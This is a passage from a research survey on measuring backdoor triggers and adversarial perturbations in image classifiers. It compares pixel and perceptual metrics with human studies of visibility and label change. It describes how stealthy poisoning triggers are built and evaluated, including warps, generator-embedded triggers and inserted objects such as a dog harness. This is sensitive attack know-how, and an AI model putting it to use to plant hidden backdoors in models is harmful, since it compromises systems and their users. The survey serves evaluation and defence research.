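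The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the two images one small window at a time and averages the results. Sen and colleagues used windows 7 pixels wide. For matching windows x and y, the score is a product of three factors:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the average value in a window, σ is the standard deviation, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and the C terms are small constants that prevent division by zero. The factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1.

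Brightening every value in the 32×32 image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 5.5, almost twice that of the patch. But contrast and pattern stay the same, so a window whose average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 still has an SSIM of about 0.98. A small patch can also keep a high SSIM because it affects only the windows that overlap it. SSIM falls most when a trigger disturbs the pattern everywhere, for example when the attacker mixes a second picture into the whole image.

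Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares how a neural network responds to the two images. ("Patch" here means a region of an image, not a trigger.) The calculation starts by running both images through an image classifier and recording the activations, which are the numbers that each layer outputs. At every position in a layer, these form a short vector, and the program scales it to length 1. It then divides the layer's activations by √(w·h), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all the layers gives one long vector φ(x) for each image, and the distance is

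d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

which is 0 for identical images. The original version also weights the activations to fit a set of human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out, since the score tracks human vision well without them. Unlike the other measures, LPIPS has no simple rule for which triggers do badly, because the answer depends on what the chosen network responds to.

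### How ten backdoor attacks score

In their October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues computed all of these measures except L0, along with several others, for ten backdoor attacks on four image collections. They call it a "tri-space" study because they also measured traces of the backdoor in the model's internal representations and in its weights.

Three of the triggers show how much the measures differ. The first is a small patch like that of Gu and colleagues. The second is a fixed picture that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole image, and the third is a slight warp of the whole image. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs of vehicles and animals:

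| Measure | Patch | Blended picture | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13.2 | 230 | 46.5 |
| L2 | 2.84 | 4.92 | 1.42 |
| L∞ | 0.811 | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 25.8 | 21.0 | 31.5 |
| SSIM | 0.956 | 0.784 | 0.978 |
| LPIPS | 0.0044 | 0.0483 | 0.0043 |

Of the three changes, the patch is the smallest by L1, the second smallest by L2 and by far the largest by L∞. Its LPIPS score is nearly the same as the warp's. An author could therefore cite a standard measure to call the patch either faint or conspicuous.

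Tajalli and colleagues compared how the measures rank 76 backdoored models, which differed in attack, image collection and share of poisoned data. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Within one image collection, the correlation between input measures averaged 0.69. Some of that agreement is automatic, since PSNR and MSE always give the same order. L∞ agreed least with the other measures, and its correlation with them was sometimes negative.

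The input measures were almost useless for predicting traces inside the model. Their average correlation was −0.09 with measures of internal representations and −0.28 with measures of the weights. The negative correlation with the weight measures suggests that fainter triggers leave stronger traces in the weights, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07 when Tajalli and colleagues pooled the four collections and allowed for the similarity between models that share an attack.

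The scores also depend on whether the experimenter measures the poisoned training images or the triggered test images. Narcissus, a label-consistent attack that uses a computed noise pattern, applies its trigger about three times as strongly at test time as in training. On CIFAR-10, L∞ rises from 0.063 in the poisoned samples to 0.188 in the triggered test inputs, and L2 rises from 3.4 to 10.0. PSNR falls from 24.2 to 14.9 decibels, and SSIM falls from 0.818 to 0.532.

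Image size affected PSNR as the formulas predict. One attack, DFBA, uses a patch of fixed size. Its L2 was about 3.0 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, whose images measured 80×80 pixels in this study, but its PSNR was 25.3 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 33.1 on Imagenette.

A good similarity score does not show that the backdoor works either. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image, had a PSNR of about 40.6 decibels on Imagenette. The trigger looked the same whether the attacker poisoned 5% or 0.3% of the training data, but the attack success rate was 73.6% at the higher poisoning rate and 1% at the lower one.

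Tajalli and colleagues tested no human viewers, and they describe the input measures as imperfect proxies for human perception.

### How well the scores match human judgements

Sen and colleagues tested pixel distances by having people adjust images. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed the attention checks. If a distance matches human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph should be equally far from the original.

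One comparison tests every p-norm at once. If a change alters s values by the same amount a, its distance is a·s^(1/p). If a p-norm matched human perception, two changes with the same s would therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or clustered around the eyes. The median strength at which people noticed the change was 62 on the 0–255 scale when it was scattered and 37 when it was around the eyes. No p-norm can explain this difference, because none depends on where the changed pixels are.

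A result for the panda is even harder to reconcile with pixel distances. People noticed a change to a central square at a median strength of 6, but noticed the same kind of change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. At equal strength, the two changes are the same size under L∞, and the change to the whole photograph is larger under every other p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

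SSIM failed the same kind of test, as did a distance computed from the last hidden layer of a neural network. For the macaw, people noticed scattered red dots at a median network distance of 1.8, but adversarial noise only at 13.6. The noise had been computed to fool that same network, which probably explains why it changed the network's representation so much before people noticed it. This is a reason for caution about measuring an attack with the network it targets, though the result does not apply directly to LPIPS, which compares many layers. The 3-norm fitted best of the measures tested, but the distances at which people noticed a change still varied considerably.

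Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, found much higher agreement between the metrics and human ratings. They applied six evasion attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, and 18 people rated how visible the change was in each of the 360 results, with the original alongside. L∞ had the lowest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.65. L2 and PSNR both reached 0.96, and SSIM reached 0.94.

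They concluded that p-norms are unsuitable and that image-processing scores should replace them. Their data support the case against L∞ but barely support the one against L2. All their images were the same size, so PSNR should rank them exactly as L2 does, and the two rank correlations are identical. Agreement with human ratings was probably high because all six attacks add computed noise, at strengths from invisible to very annoying. Sen and colleagues instead varied the shape and position of the change, which pixel distances fail to capture.

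LPIPS agreed well with human judgments in a test by Laidlaw and colleagues. They showed online participants an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The study used seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is equally reliable for a single image.

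Laidlaw and colleagues also found that L2 and L∞ distances vary widely between types of attack, while LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that people find similarly visible. A single LPIPS budget can therefore cover several kinds of change. They trained one classifier to resist changes within an LPIPS budget and another within an L2 budget, then tested both on five types of attack, including L2. The LPIPS classifier withstood all five on 32.5% of test images, although it had trained against none of them, and the L2 classifier did so on 12.3%. However, they left out patch attacks, because a patch can be visible without changing the class, so their 0.94 result does not apply to the classic backdoor trigger.

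Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, did include patches. They compared 24 measures with 30,369 judgements by computer science students on 20 evasion and backdoor attacks, some in more than one version. One group saw each altered image next to its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged whether other images looked benign or suspicious. A third group made the same judgement with no clean images for reference.

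In the table below, the first column of figures comes from Fezza and colleagues and the other three from Liu and colleagues. A positive correlation means people more often noticed, or objected to, the images that scored as more altered on the measure.

| Measure | Noise attacks, original shown | All attacks, original shown | All attacks, other clean images shown | All attacks, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
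| L0 | 0.92 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| L2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | Not tested | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

L0 changes most between the two studies. Among noise attacks, touching more pixels goes with a more visible change. Once the comparison includes patches, which touch few pixels but are easy to see, the relationship disappears. (Liu and colleagues had only 23 attack settings to correlate, so values between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance.)

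The other measures are much less useful when people cannot see the original. People then judge whether the image looks suspicious, rather than whether they can tell it apart from the original, and distance from the original is a poor guide to suspicion. For example, a backdoor attack that applies an Instagram colour filter to the whole photograph had the lowest PSNR of all the attacks. People spotted the difference in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but marked the image as suspicious in only 33% to 39% of judgements made without the original.

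For attacks that spread noise over the whole image, the scores remained useful even when people could not see the original. PSNR and LPIPS both correlated with human judgments at about 0.8 when people had other clean images for reference, and at 0.75 when they had none. Correlations were weak within the other categories of attack, including patches. Liu and colleagues therefore accept some scores as a substitute for human tests of noise attacks, but otherwise regard human tests as the standard.

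### What a small distance establishes about human-invariance

Participants in these four studies judged whether a picture had changed, how visible the change was, or whether the picture looked suspicious. They were not asked what the picture showed, so even a score that correlated perfectly with their answers would not show that people still classify the altered picture correctly.

A small distance can be indirect evidence that people still classify a perturbed input correctly, because they will give it the same label if they can't distinguish it from the original. This argument requires a visibility threshold measured on people, for the same kind of change and under similar viewing conditions. The usual perturbation budgets don't always stay below such a threshold. Liu and colleagues concluded that noise of 8/255 over the whole image is generally noticeable.

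Once a change is large enough to see, an image's distance from the original no longer shows whether people will still classify it correctly. In an earlier experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, which Sen and colleagues describe, people sometimes put two altered thumbnails in different classes although both were equally far from the original, so at most one of them could have kept the original's class.

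A large distance does not show that the class has changed, either. Borji points out that slightly rotating or shifting an image can produce a large p-norm distance, although people hardly see a difference. A strict limit on distance would exclude such changes and the yellow Post-it note on the stop sign.

Researchers also tend to report a score as an average over many images, which can hide the cases where the trigger covers the object. A sticker with a fixed size in pixels has a similar L2 distance on every photograph, however much of the object it covers. Manoj and Blum's β, the share of inputs whose class the trigger changes, cannot be estimated from the average distance because it requires a label for each triggered image.

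## Experiments on whether people still classify altered inputs correctly

Experimenters test human-invariance directly by showing people altered inputs and asking what they are. People sometimes mislabel clean pictures too, especially small ones, so experimenters have to compare people's accuracy on altered and clean pictures.

### A distance budget does not guarantee the label

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether 399 people in the United States still classified altered images correctly. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three separate studies covered the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. The L0 study used handwritten digits, and the other two used CIFAR-10 photographs.

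Within each study, a participant saw only one of three kinds of picture. Some saw clean pictures. Others saw ordinary adversarial pictures, which a program had altered to fool a neural network. The rest saw pictures that were about as far from the originals but that the experimenters had altered to mislead people as well as the network. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Distance from the original | Clean | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
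|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

An existing attack program changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels in the 75 digits. A team member then edited the same digits by hand in a photo editor and changed 4.5%, or about 35 of the 784 pixels. By majority vote, none of the hand-edited digits kept its original label. The people who saw them were nearly as confident as those who saw clean digits, so they were reading a different digit rather than guessing at an unreadable picture.

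For the photographs, a program made both kinds of altered picture under the same L2 or L∞ limit, steering one kind towards a high SSIM with the original and the other towards a low SSIM.

The last column of the table shows that keeping a change within a budget does not guarantee human-invariance. A model trained to give the same answer to every picture within such a budget will give some answers that most people reject.

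The results do not show that ordinary attacks change the class. The pictures in the last column were designed to mislead people, and an attacker who only wants to fool a model has no reason to make such pictures. For L0 and L2, people were not significantly less accurate on ordinary adversarial pictures than on clean ones. Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that the attacks in earlier papers were perceptible.

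The L∞ result is less reassuring, because the ordinary attack significantly reduced accuracy, by 12 points. The program had also been adjusted to keep these pictures similar to the originals, so a plain attack of the same strength might reduce accuracy further. However, both budgets are large. The L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the common budget of 8/255, and the L2 budget is about three and a half times the L2 distance that noise of 8/255 produces on a picture of this size. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 budget themselves because they found no accepted limit in the literature.

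The problem is hard to solve by choosing a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labeller if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They proved that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify every new input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving the input the label of the nearest example.

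### When people change their answer and the model does not

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) automated the search for such examples on handwritten digits in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their program compared a digit with training digits of other classes, including slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized versions of them, then picked a close match and altered the original towards it. Successful edits under L0 changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under L∞, the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

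Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The edits changed the human label in 55% of cases under L0 and 21% under L∞. These rates appear to count a label as changed when the most common answer differed from the original. Under a stricter rule, by which at least 70% of viewers had to agree on the new label, the counts fell to 48 and 14 out of 100. (The follow-up by Tramèr and colleagues gives 55 as the L0 count under the stricter rule, but also reports 34 pictures that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which would make 107 pictures out of 100.)

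Under the stricter rule, the 18 pictures without a consensus count as neither successes nor failures. The edits caused this disagreement, since viewers agreed unanimously on the correct label for 98 of the 100 clean digits, and more than 90% of them chose the correct label for the other two.

Jacobsen and colleagues then tested six models on the pictures whose human label had changed. Under L∞, five of the models matched the new human label on none of the pictures, and the sixth matched it on one. When a model was wrong, it had kept the original label. The researchers concluded that robust training makes this kind of error more likely, but their figures support that only weakly. One of the five models that scored zero had no robust training, and under L0 it matched the new human label on 54% of the pictures, within the 27% to 58% range of the robustly trained models.

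The follow-up by Tramèr and colleagues provides stronger evidence. An undefended model agreed with people's new labels on 80% of the L0 pictures, compared with 27% to 58% for the robust models. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, it agreed on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for the robust models. They also trained a series of models to resist changes of increasing size, and agreement with people fell as the size increased. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

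Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label other than the original. On 100 digits that their program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label to 96% but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of them had edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

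These perturbation budgets are roughly ten times the usual budget for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because digits were the only images for which anyone had trained models that resist such large changes.

### Ordinary attacks that change the label anyway

An attack program can usually fool an undefended model with a pattern that means nothing to people. Most such patterns don't fool a robust model, so the program may instead add features of another class to the image. People may then no longer give the image its original label, even though nobody intended to mislead them.

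*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes an attack on a leading robust model for the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, using a popular set of attack programs called AutoAttack. People then labelled the attacked and clean versions of the 2,629 test pictures that the model misclassified. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Using the human answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures, or 28%, to be invalid as tests of the model.

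A benchmark that counts all 2,629 pictures as errors therefore overstates the model's error rate. The researchers selected pictures that had fooled a very robust model, so 28% is not the rate at which attacks change the human label in general. A weaker model would also fail on many pictures that people still recognize easily.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a less formal example. An attack within the usual budget of 8/255 had made a model misclassify pictures, for instance by turning a house into a road. When a lecturer showed the attacked pictures to an audience and offered a limited set of classes, the audience agreed with the attacker's target label. The note does not report the number of viewers or answers, so it shows at most that an attack within the usual budget can change the class people see.

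Some attacks on face recognition change a person's appearance instead of adding noise, and can easily make the person unrecognisable. In a study for *StyleAT* (2026), a defence against such attacks, 181 people judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. They were right about 85% of the time on clean pairs. Accuracy fell to 64.8% and 69.8% at the lowest strengths shown for two kinds of attack, and to 33.2% and 47% at the highest.

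The researchers used these results to justify capping the attacks at the highest strengths they had tested. That cap is too high if the aim is human-invariance, because people did no better at those strengths than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time with only two possible answers. When a face-recognition model fails on such a picture, the picture may no longer resemble the person.

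### Brief and unhurried viewing

In most of these studies, people could look at a picture for as long as they liked, but a driver or a guard may only get a glance. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people with very little time make the same mistakes as models in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*.

The researchers computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding to each a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of vision. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, a visible change. Thirty-eight viewers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

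Noise can make any picture harder to recognize, so the experimenters included a control in which they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping kept the perturbation's strength and texture, but it no longer lined up with the animal or vegetable in the photograph. The flipped versions rarely caused the networks to misclassify the picture.

| Choice | Viewers | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped-noise pictures |
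|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, viewers might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which suggests that the perturbation did more than degrade the picture.

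The effect on accuracy was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, probably from the same data. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one, while the networks that the perturbations targeted misclassified every adversarial picture.

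These pictures are human-invariant only if people classify them correctly when they have time to look. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, the later version of the 2018 paper, invites readers to look at the examples and check that the original class is still clear. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this on the cat and dog pictures with about 50 people and no time limit. People still classified most of the adversarially perturbed pictures correctly, with an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. The researchers accept that some of the extra errors may have occurred because the noise covered important parts of the animal.

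They also found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures with weaker perturbations, of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. This is the more direct evidence that such perturbations preserve the class.

Their main experiments used these weaker perturbations in a different task. Participants viewed two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, they might choose which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2, people chose the version perturbed towards the given class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

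With about 390 participants, even a two-point effect was statistically reliable. But it provides little evidence about human-invariance, because someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like than another still knows that both are omelettes.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations from a robust model can have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used models that differed only in how much robust training they had received. They used each model to alter photographs of animals, either away from the correct class or towards a chosen one. People saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

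At an L2 distance of 30, perturbations generated with an ordinary model barely affected people's answers. With perturbations from the best robust model, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The experimenters corrected these figures for participants who answered at random.

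An L2 distance of 30 is small for these pictures, which have 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, it would change each value by about 0.08, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of this size left people's answers stable. Mixing in part of a real photograph from the target class also left them stable, doing no better than chance at this distance.

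The effect begins well below an L2 distance of 30. People named the target class more than 10% of the time, after correction, once the distance reached about 9. Noise of 8/255 on every value, the usual budget for evasion attacks, has an L2 distance of about 12 on pictures of this size, which is within the range where some people change their answer. This comparison is rough because an L2 budget lets the program concentrate its changes in one part of the picture, while a limit of 8/255 per value does not.

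Gaziv and colleagues found much the same disruption for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing does not seem to explain these results, although they did not test unlimited viewing. The change in the picture is a more natural explanation here than in the experiments with cats and dogs, because a photograph of a dog altered towards "bird" contains visible bird-like features.

At the same L2 distance, perturbations made against an ordinary model usually did not change how people classified the input, while those made against a robust model usually did. The type of model that an attacker targets can therefore matter as much as the allowed size of the perturbation. Evaluators who attack robust models have the most reason to check the labels with people.

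### A robust model as a stand-in for a person

Robust models may predict which changes will affect people, but Gaziv and colleagues' models were not accurate enough for an evaluator to use their labels in place of people's, even on the study's own pictures. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as strong to change their answers as often as a similar model did.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, put the idea to a harder test. They took four leading robust classifiers and searched for "controversial stimuli", pictures that two of the classifiers confidently place in different classes. A program adjusted the input to an image generator until, for example, one classifier labeled the picture "lion" and the other labeled it "race car". Because the program used a generator instead of changing single pixels,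 the pictures had object-like shapes, although some were odd or ambiguous.

The result was 1,008 pictures. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, choosing between the two disputed classes with no time limit. Each classifier agreed with people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at it. The majority answer of the other nine viewers matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

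The experiment's design guaranteed an average score of 50% across the four classifiers. The two classifiers compared on each picture always disagreed, and people had to choose one of their two answers, so each choice matched exactly one classifier. One classifier could still have matched people well while the others did badly. Reznik and colleagues simulated that case and found that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%, but none of the four came close to that score.

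Human uncertainty does not explain the mismatch either. The four classifiers agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on pictures that all ten viewers placed in the same class. Results were similar when people said they were certain.

Models are tested more fairly as substitutes for human judges when the pictures were not designed to mislead them. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other robust classifiers on all 1,008 pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how a person would label such pictures would therefore do better to ask a second person than to use one of these models. Choosing the most robust model would not help, because a model's score on the standard robustness test did not predict its agreement with people.

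These pictures are hard cases by design, and none is a photograph with an attacker's trigger added, so the figures don't measure how often a robust model would misclassify a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. They show that a model can resist small changes to ordinary photographs and still not classify other pictures as people do. This matters because triggered inputs often fall outside the clean data. A robust model can help to find pictures that may have changed class, as one did for Gaziv and colleagues, but if it still assigns the original class, that is weak evidence that people would too. The evidence is weakest if the attacker optimised the picture against that same model.

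### How the question shapes the answer

How often people seem to agree with a model depends partly on which answers they can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will classify many kinds of adversarial images, including ones that look like television static, and argues from this that people and machines rely on some of the same features.

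*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. In its experiments, agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people matched a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few available labels. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and labels, among other things, agreement fell to near chance.

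Most of the experiments above made people pick a label from a fixed list, which can make a picture seem more human-invariant than it is. If the list has two labels and the picture is unreadable, about half of the answers will be correct by luck. People may also choose "dog" for a badly damaged photograph because the only other option is "cabbage". A viewer who sees a third thing, or nothing at all, cannot say so. Adding an answer such as "I can't tell" would help reveal these pictures.

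An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across pictures. The 79% accuracy for the ordinary L∞ attack of Sharif and colleagues could mean that about a fifth of the pictures were misclassified by every viewer, or that every picture was misclassified by about a fifth of the viewers. In the second case, all the pictures would pass a test based on the most common answer. Reporting the answers for each picture would show how the errors were spread.

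Labelling tests matter even more for text than for images. Elsayed and colleagues point out that readers can perceive a change to even a single character, so an attacker cannot rely on invisible changes as they could in a photograph. The attacker can still try to preserve the meaning, but the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether they succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to alter a document's meaning with as few changes as possible. These edits are like changing a few pixels to turn a 3 into an 8, and only a reader's label can distinguish them from equally small edits that preserve the meaning.

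## Experiments on whether people notice triggers

Experimenters test the two stricter demands by asking people to pick out the altered inputs. The test measures indistinguishability if people also see the originals, and suspicion if they see the altered inputs only alongside other ordinary inputs.

### The WaNet inspection test

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a test that later backdoor researchers have adapted. Its trigger slightly warps the whole image. Nguyen and Tran made triggered copies of 25 photographs of traffic signs and mixed them with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack works and what traces it leaves, then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test for four older triggers, collecting 2,000 answers for each.

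The success fooling rate is the share of answers that were wrong. It includes clean pictures that people judged to be altered as well as triggered pictures that they judged to be genuine, because people who cannot tell the two apart will also doubt the clean ones.

| Trigger | Triggered pictures judged genuine | Clean pictures judged altered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
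| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp fooled people far more often than any older trigger. But people still answered correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so the warp was perceptible.

Nguyen and Tran consider the 38.6% of warped pictures that people missed "not far away" from the 50% expected from random answers. This comparison makes the warping seem harder to notice than it was, because the number of triggers people miss also depends on how readily they call any picture altered. The participants called 17.4% of the clean pictures altered. If they had called warped pictures altered at the same rate, they would have missed 82.6% of them instead of 38.6%. The warped pictures that people caught most often were a round sign that was not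 quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

Each sign also appeared twice in the set, once clean and once triggered. A participant who remembered the first version could compare it with the second, so the test measures both whether people can tell the two versions apart and whether a triggered sign looks suspicious by itself.

### What a guesser would score

Some later tests show several pictures at once and ask which one is altered. If one picture in a group of k is altered, someone guessing at random picks the wrong one with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for a pair and 80% for a group of five. A fooling rate of 60% would be higher than random guessing produces with pairs, but well below what it produces with groups of five.

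To compare tests, suppose that people recognise the trigger in a share d of cases and guess in the rest. If F is the fooling rate and c is the rate that guessing alone would produce, then F = (1 − d) · c, so

d = 1 − F/c.

For the warp, F is 28% and c is 50%, so people recognised the trigger in about 44% of cases. They recognised the patch in about 85%. In a group-of-five test, the same recognition rate as for the warp would correspond to a fooling rate of about 45%.

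*Megatron* (2024) describes an attack on vision transformers, a type of image classifier. In its human test, volunteers saw clean pictures next to their poisoned versions and rated how alike they were, with 5 meaning "look exactly the same". More than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9. The volunteers then had to pick the malicious picture in each pair. For about half of the pictures, they were right less than 48% of the time, which is close to guessing. This result gives little information about the other half, which could include pictures that nearly everyone identified.

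The similarity ratings are better evidence of indistinguishability than the second test, in which someone who clearly sees that two pictures differ may still have to guess which is the original.

### When a fooling rate equals chance

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied training sets that developers enlarge with AI-generated images. Their attack changes the generator's internal representation of a picture so that the trigger forms as part of the picture. After describing what backdoor triggers typically look like, they showed 20 participants groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, with 200 groups for each of three image collections. The fooling rates were 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45%, averaging 80.22%.

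Xiang and colleagues call this result statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which would give a fooling rate of 80%, but they report no statistical test, margin of error or results for individual participants. Their percentages are consistent with 4,000 answers per collection, the number there would be if all 20 people had judged all 200 groups. In that case, 9,626 of the 12,000 answers would be wrong. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the fooling rate would be 79.5% to 80.9%, and a standard significance test would find no significant difference from 80% (p ≈ 0.55).

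An equivalence test is a better way to show that the rate is close to chance than a standard test that finds no difference, because a very small study would usually find no difference even if one existed. The experimenter first chooses a margin within which any difference is too small to matter, such as 2 percentage points on either side of a chance rate of 80%. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true rate of 78% or less and a true rate of 82% or more. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

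The number of answers needed depends on the margin m. For an 80% chance of passing when people really are guessing, it is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 0.8 · 0.2 / m².

| Margin around 80% | Share of triggers recognised at the lower edge | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.25% | about 550 |
| 2 points | 2.5% | about 3,400 |
| 1 point | 1.25% | about 13,700 |

If the 12,000 answers were independent, the 90% interval would be 79.6% to 80.8%, which would pass even with a 1-point margin. Each of the three collections would pass on its own with a 2-point margin, but not with a 1-point margin.

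However, answers from the same person are not independent, since some people are better at spotting triggers than others. If differences between participants accounted for just 1% of the variation in the answers, each person's 600 answers would give only as much information as about 86 independent ones, and the whole study only as much as about 1,700. The experimenters would then need about 40 participants to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. Showing more pictures to the same 20 people would barely help. The participants also judged the same groups of pictures, which reduces the information further.

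Results for each participant would show whether anyone could see the trigger. If one person in 20 recognised a tenth of the triggers, the average fooling rate would fall by only 0.4 points, which is easy to miss. That person's rate would fall from 80% to about 72%, which would be noticeable over 600 groups.

The published average is therefore good evidence that briefed viewers as a group hardly noticed the trigger, but it doesn't rule out that some individuals could. The result may also depend on the use of generated images. Xiang and colleagues point out that these have unavoidable flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify. The same trace might look odder among real photographs.

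### A dog's harness as the trigger

A trigger can also be an ordinary object in full view, like the reading glasses that fooled a face-recognition model. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such objects. A language model suggests objects that would look natural in the pictures, an image-editing model inserts one, and a third model checks that the result fits the scene. One of the triggers chosen for a set of dog photographs was a harness.

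Because the harness is in plain view, Wang and colleagues tested whether people could tell an inserted harness from a real one. They mixed 10 photographs in which the editor had added a harness with 10 in which the dog had really worn one. Forty people, who had been told how the attack works, judged whether each picture was poisoned.

Participants were wrong in 51.3% of the 800 answers, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 58.5% of the inserted harnesses as genuine and called 44% of the real ones poisoned, so they suspected the real harnesses slightly more often. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 48% to 55%, which suggests that participants did at most slightly better than guessing. But the test used only 10 triggered pictures of a single object, so it cannot show how often the editor would succeed with other objects or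 dogs.

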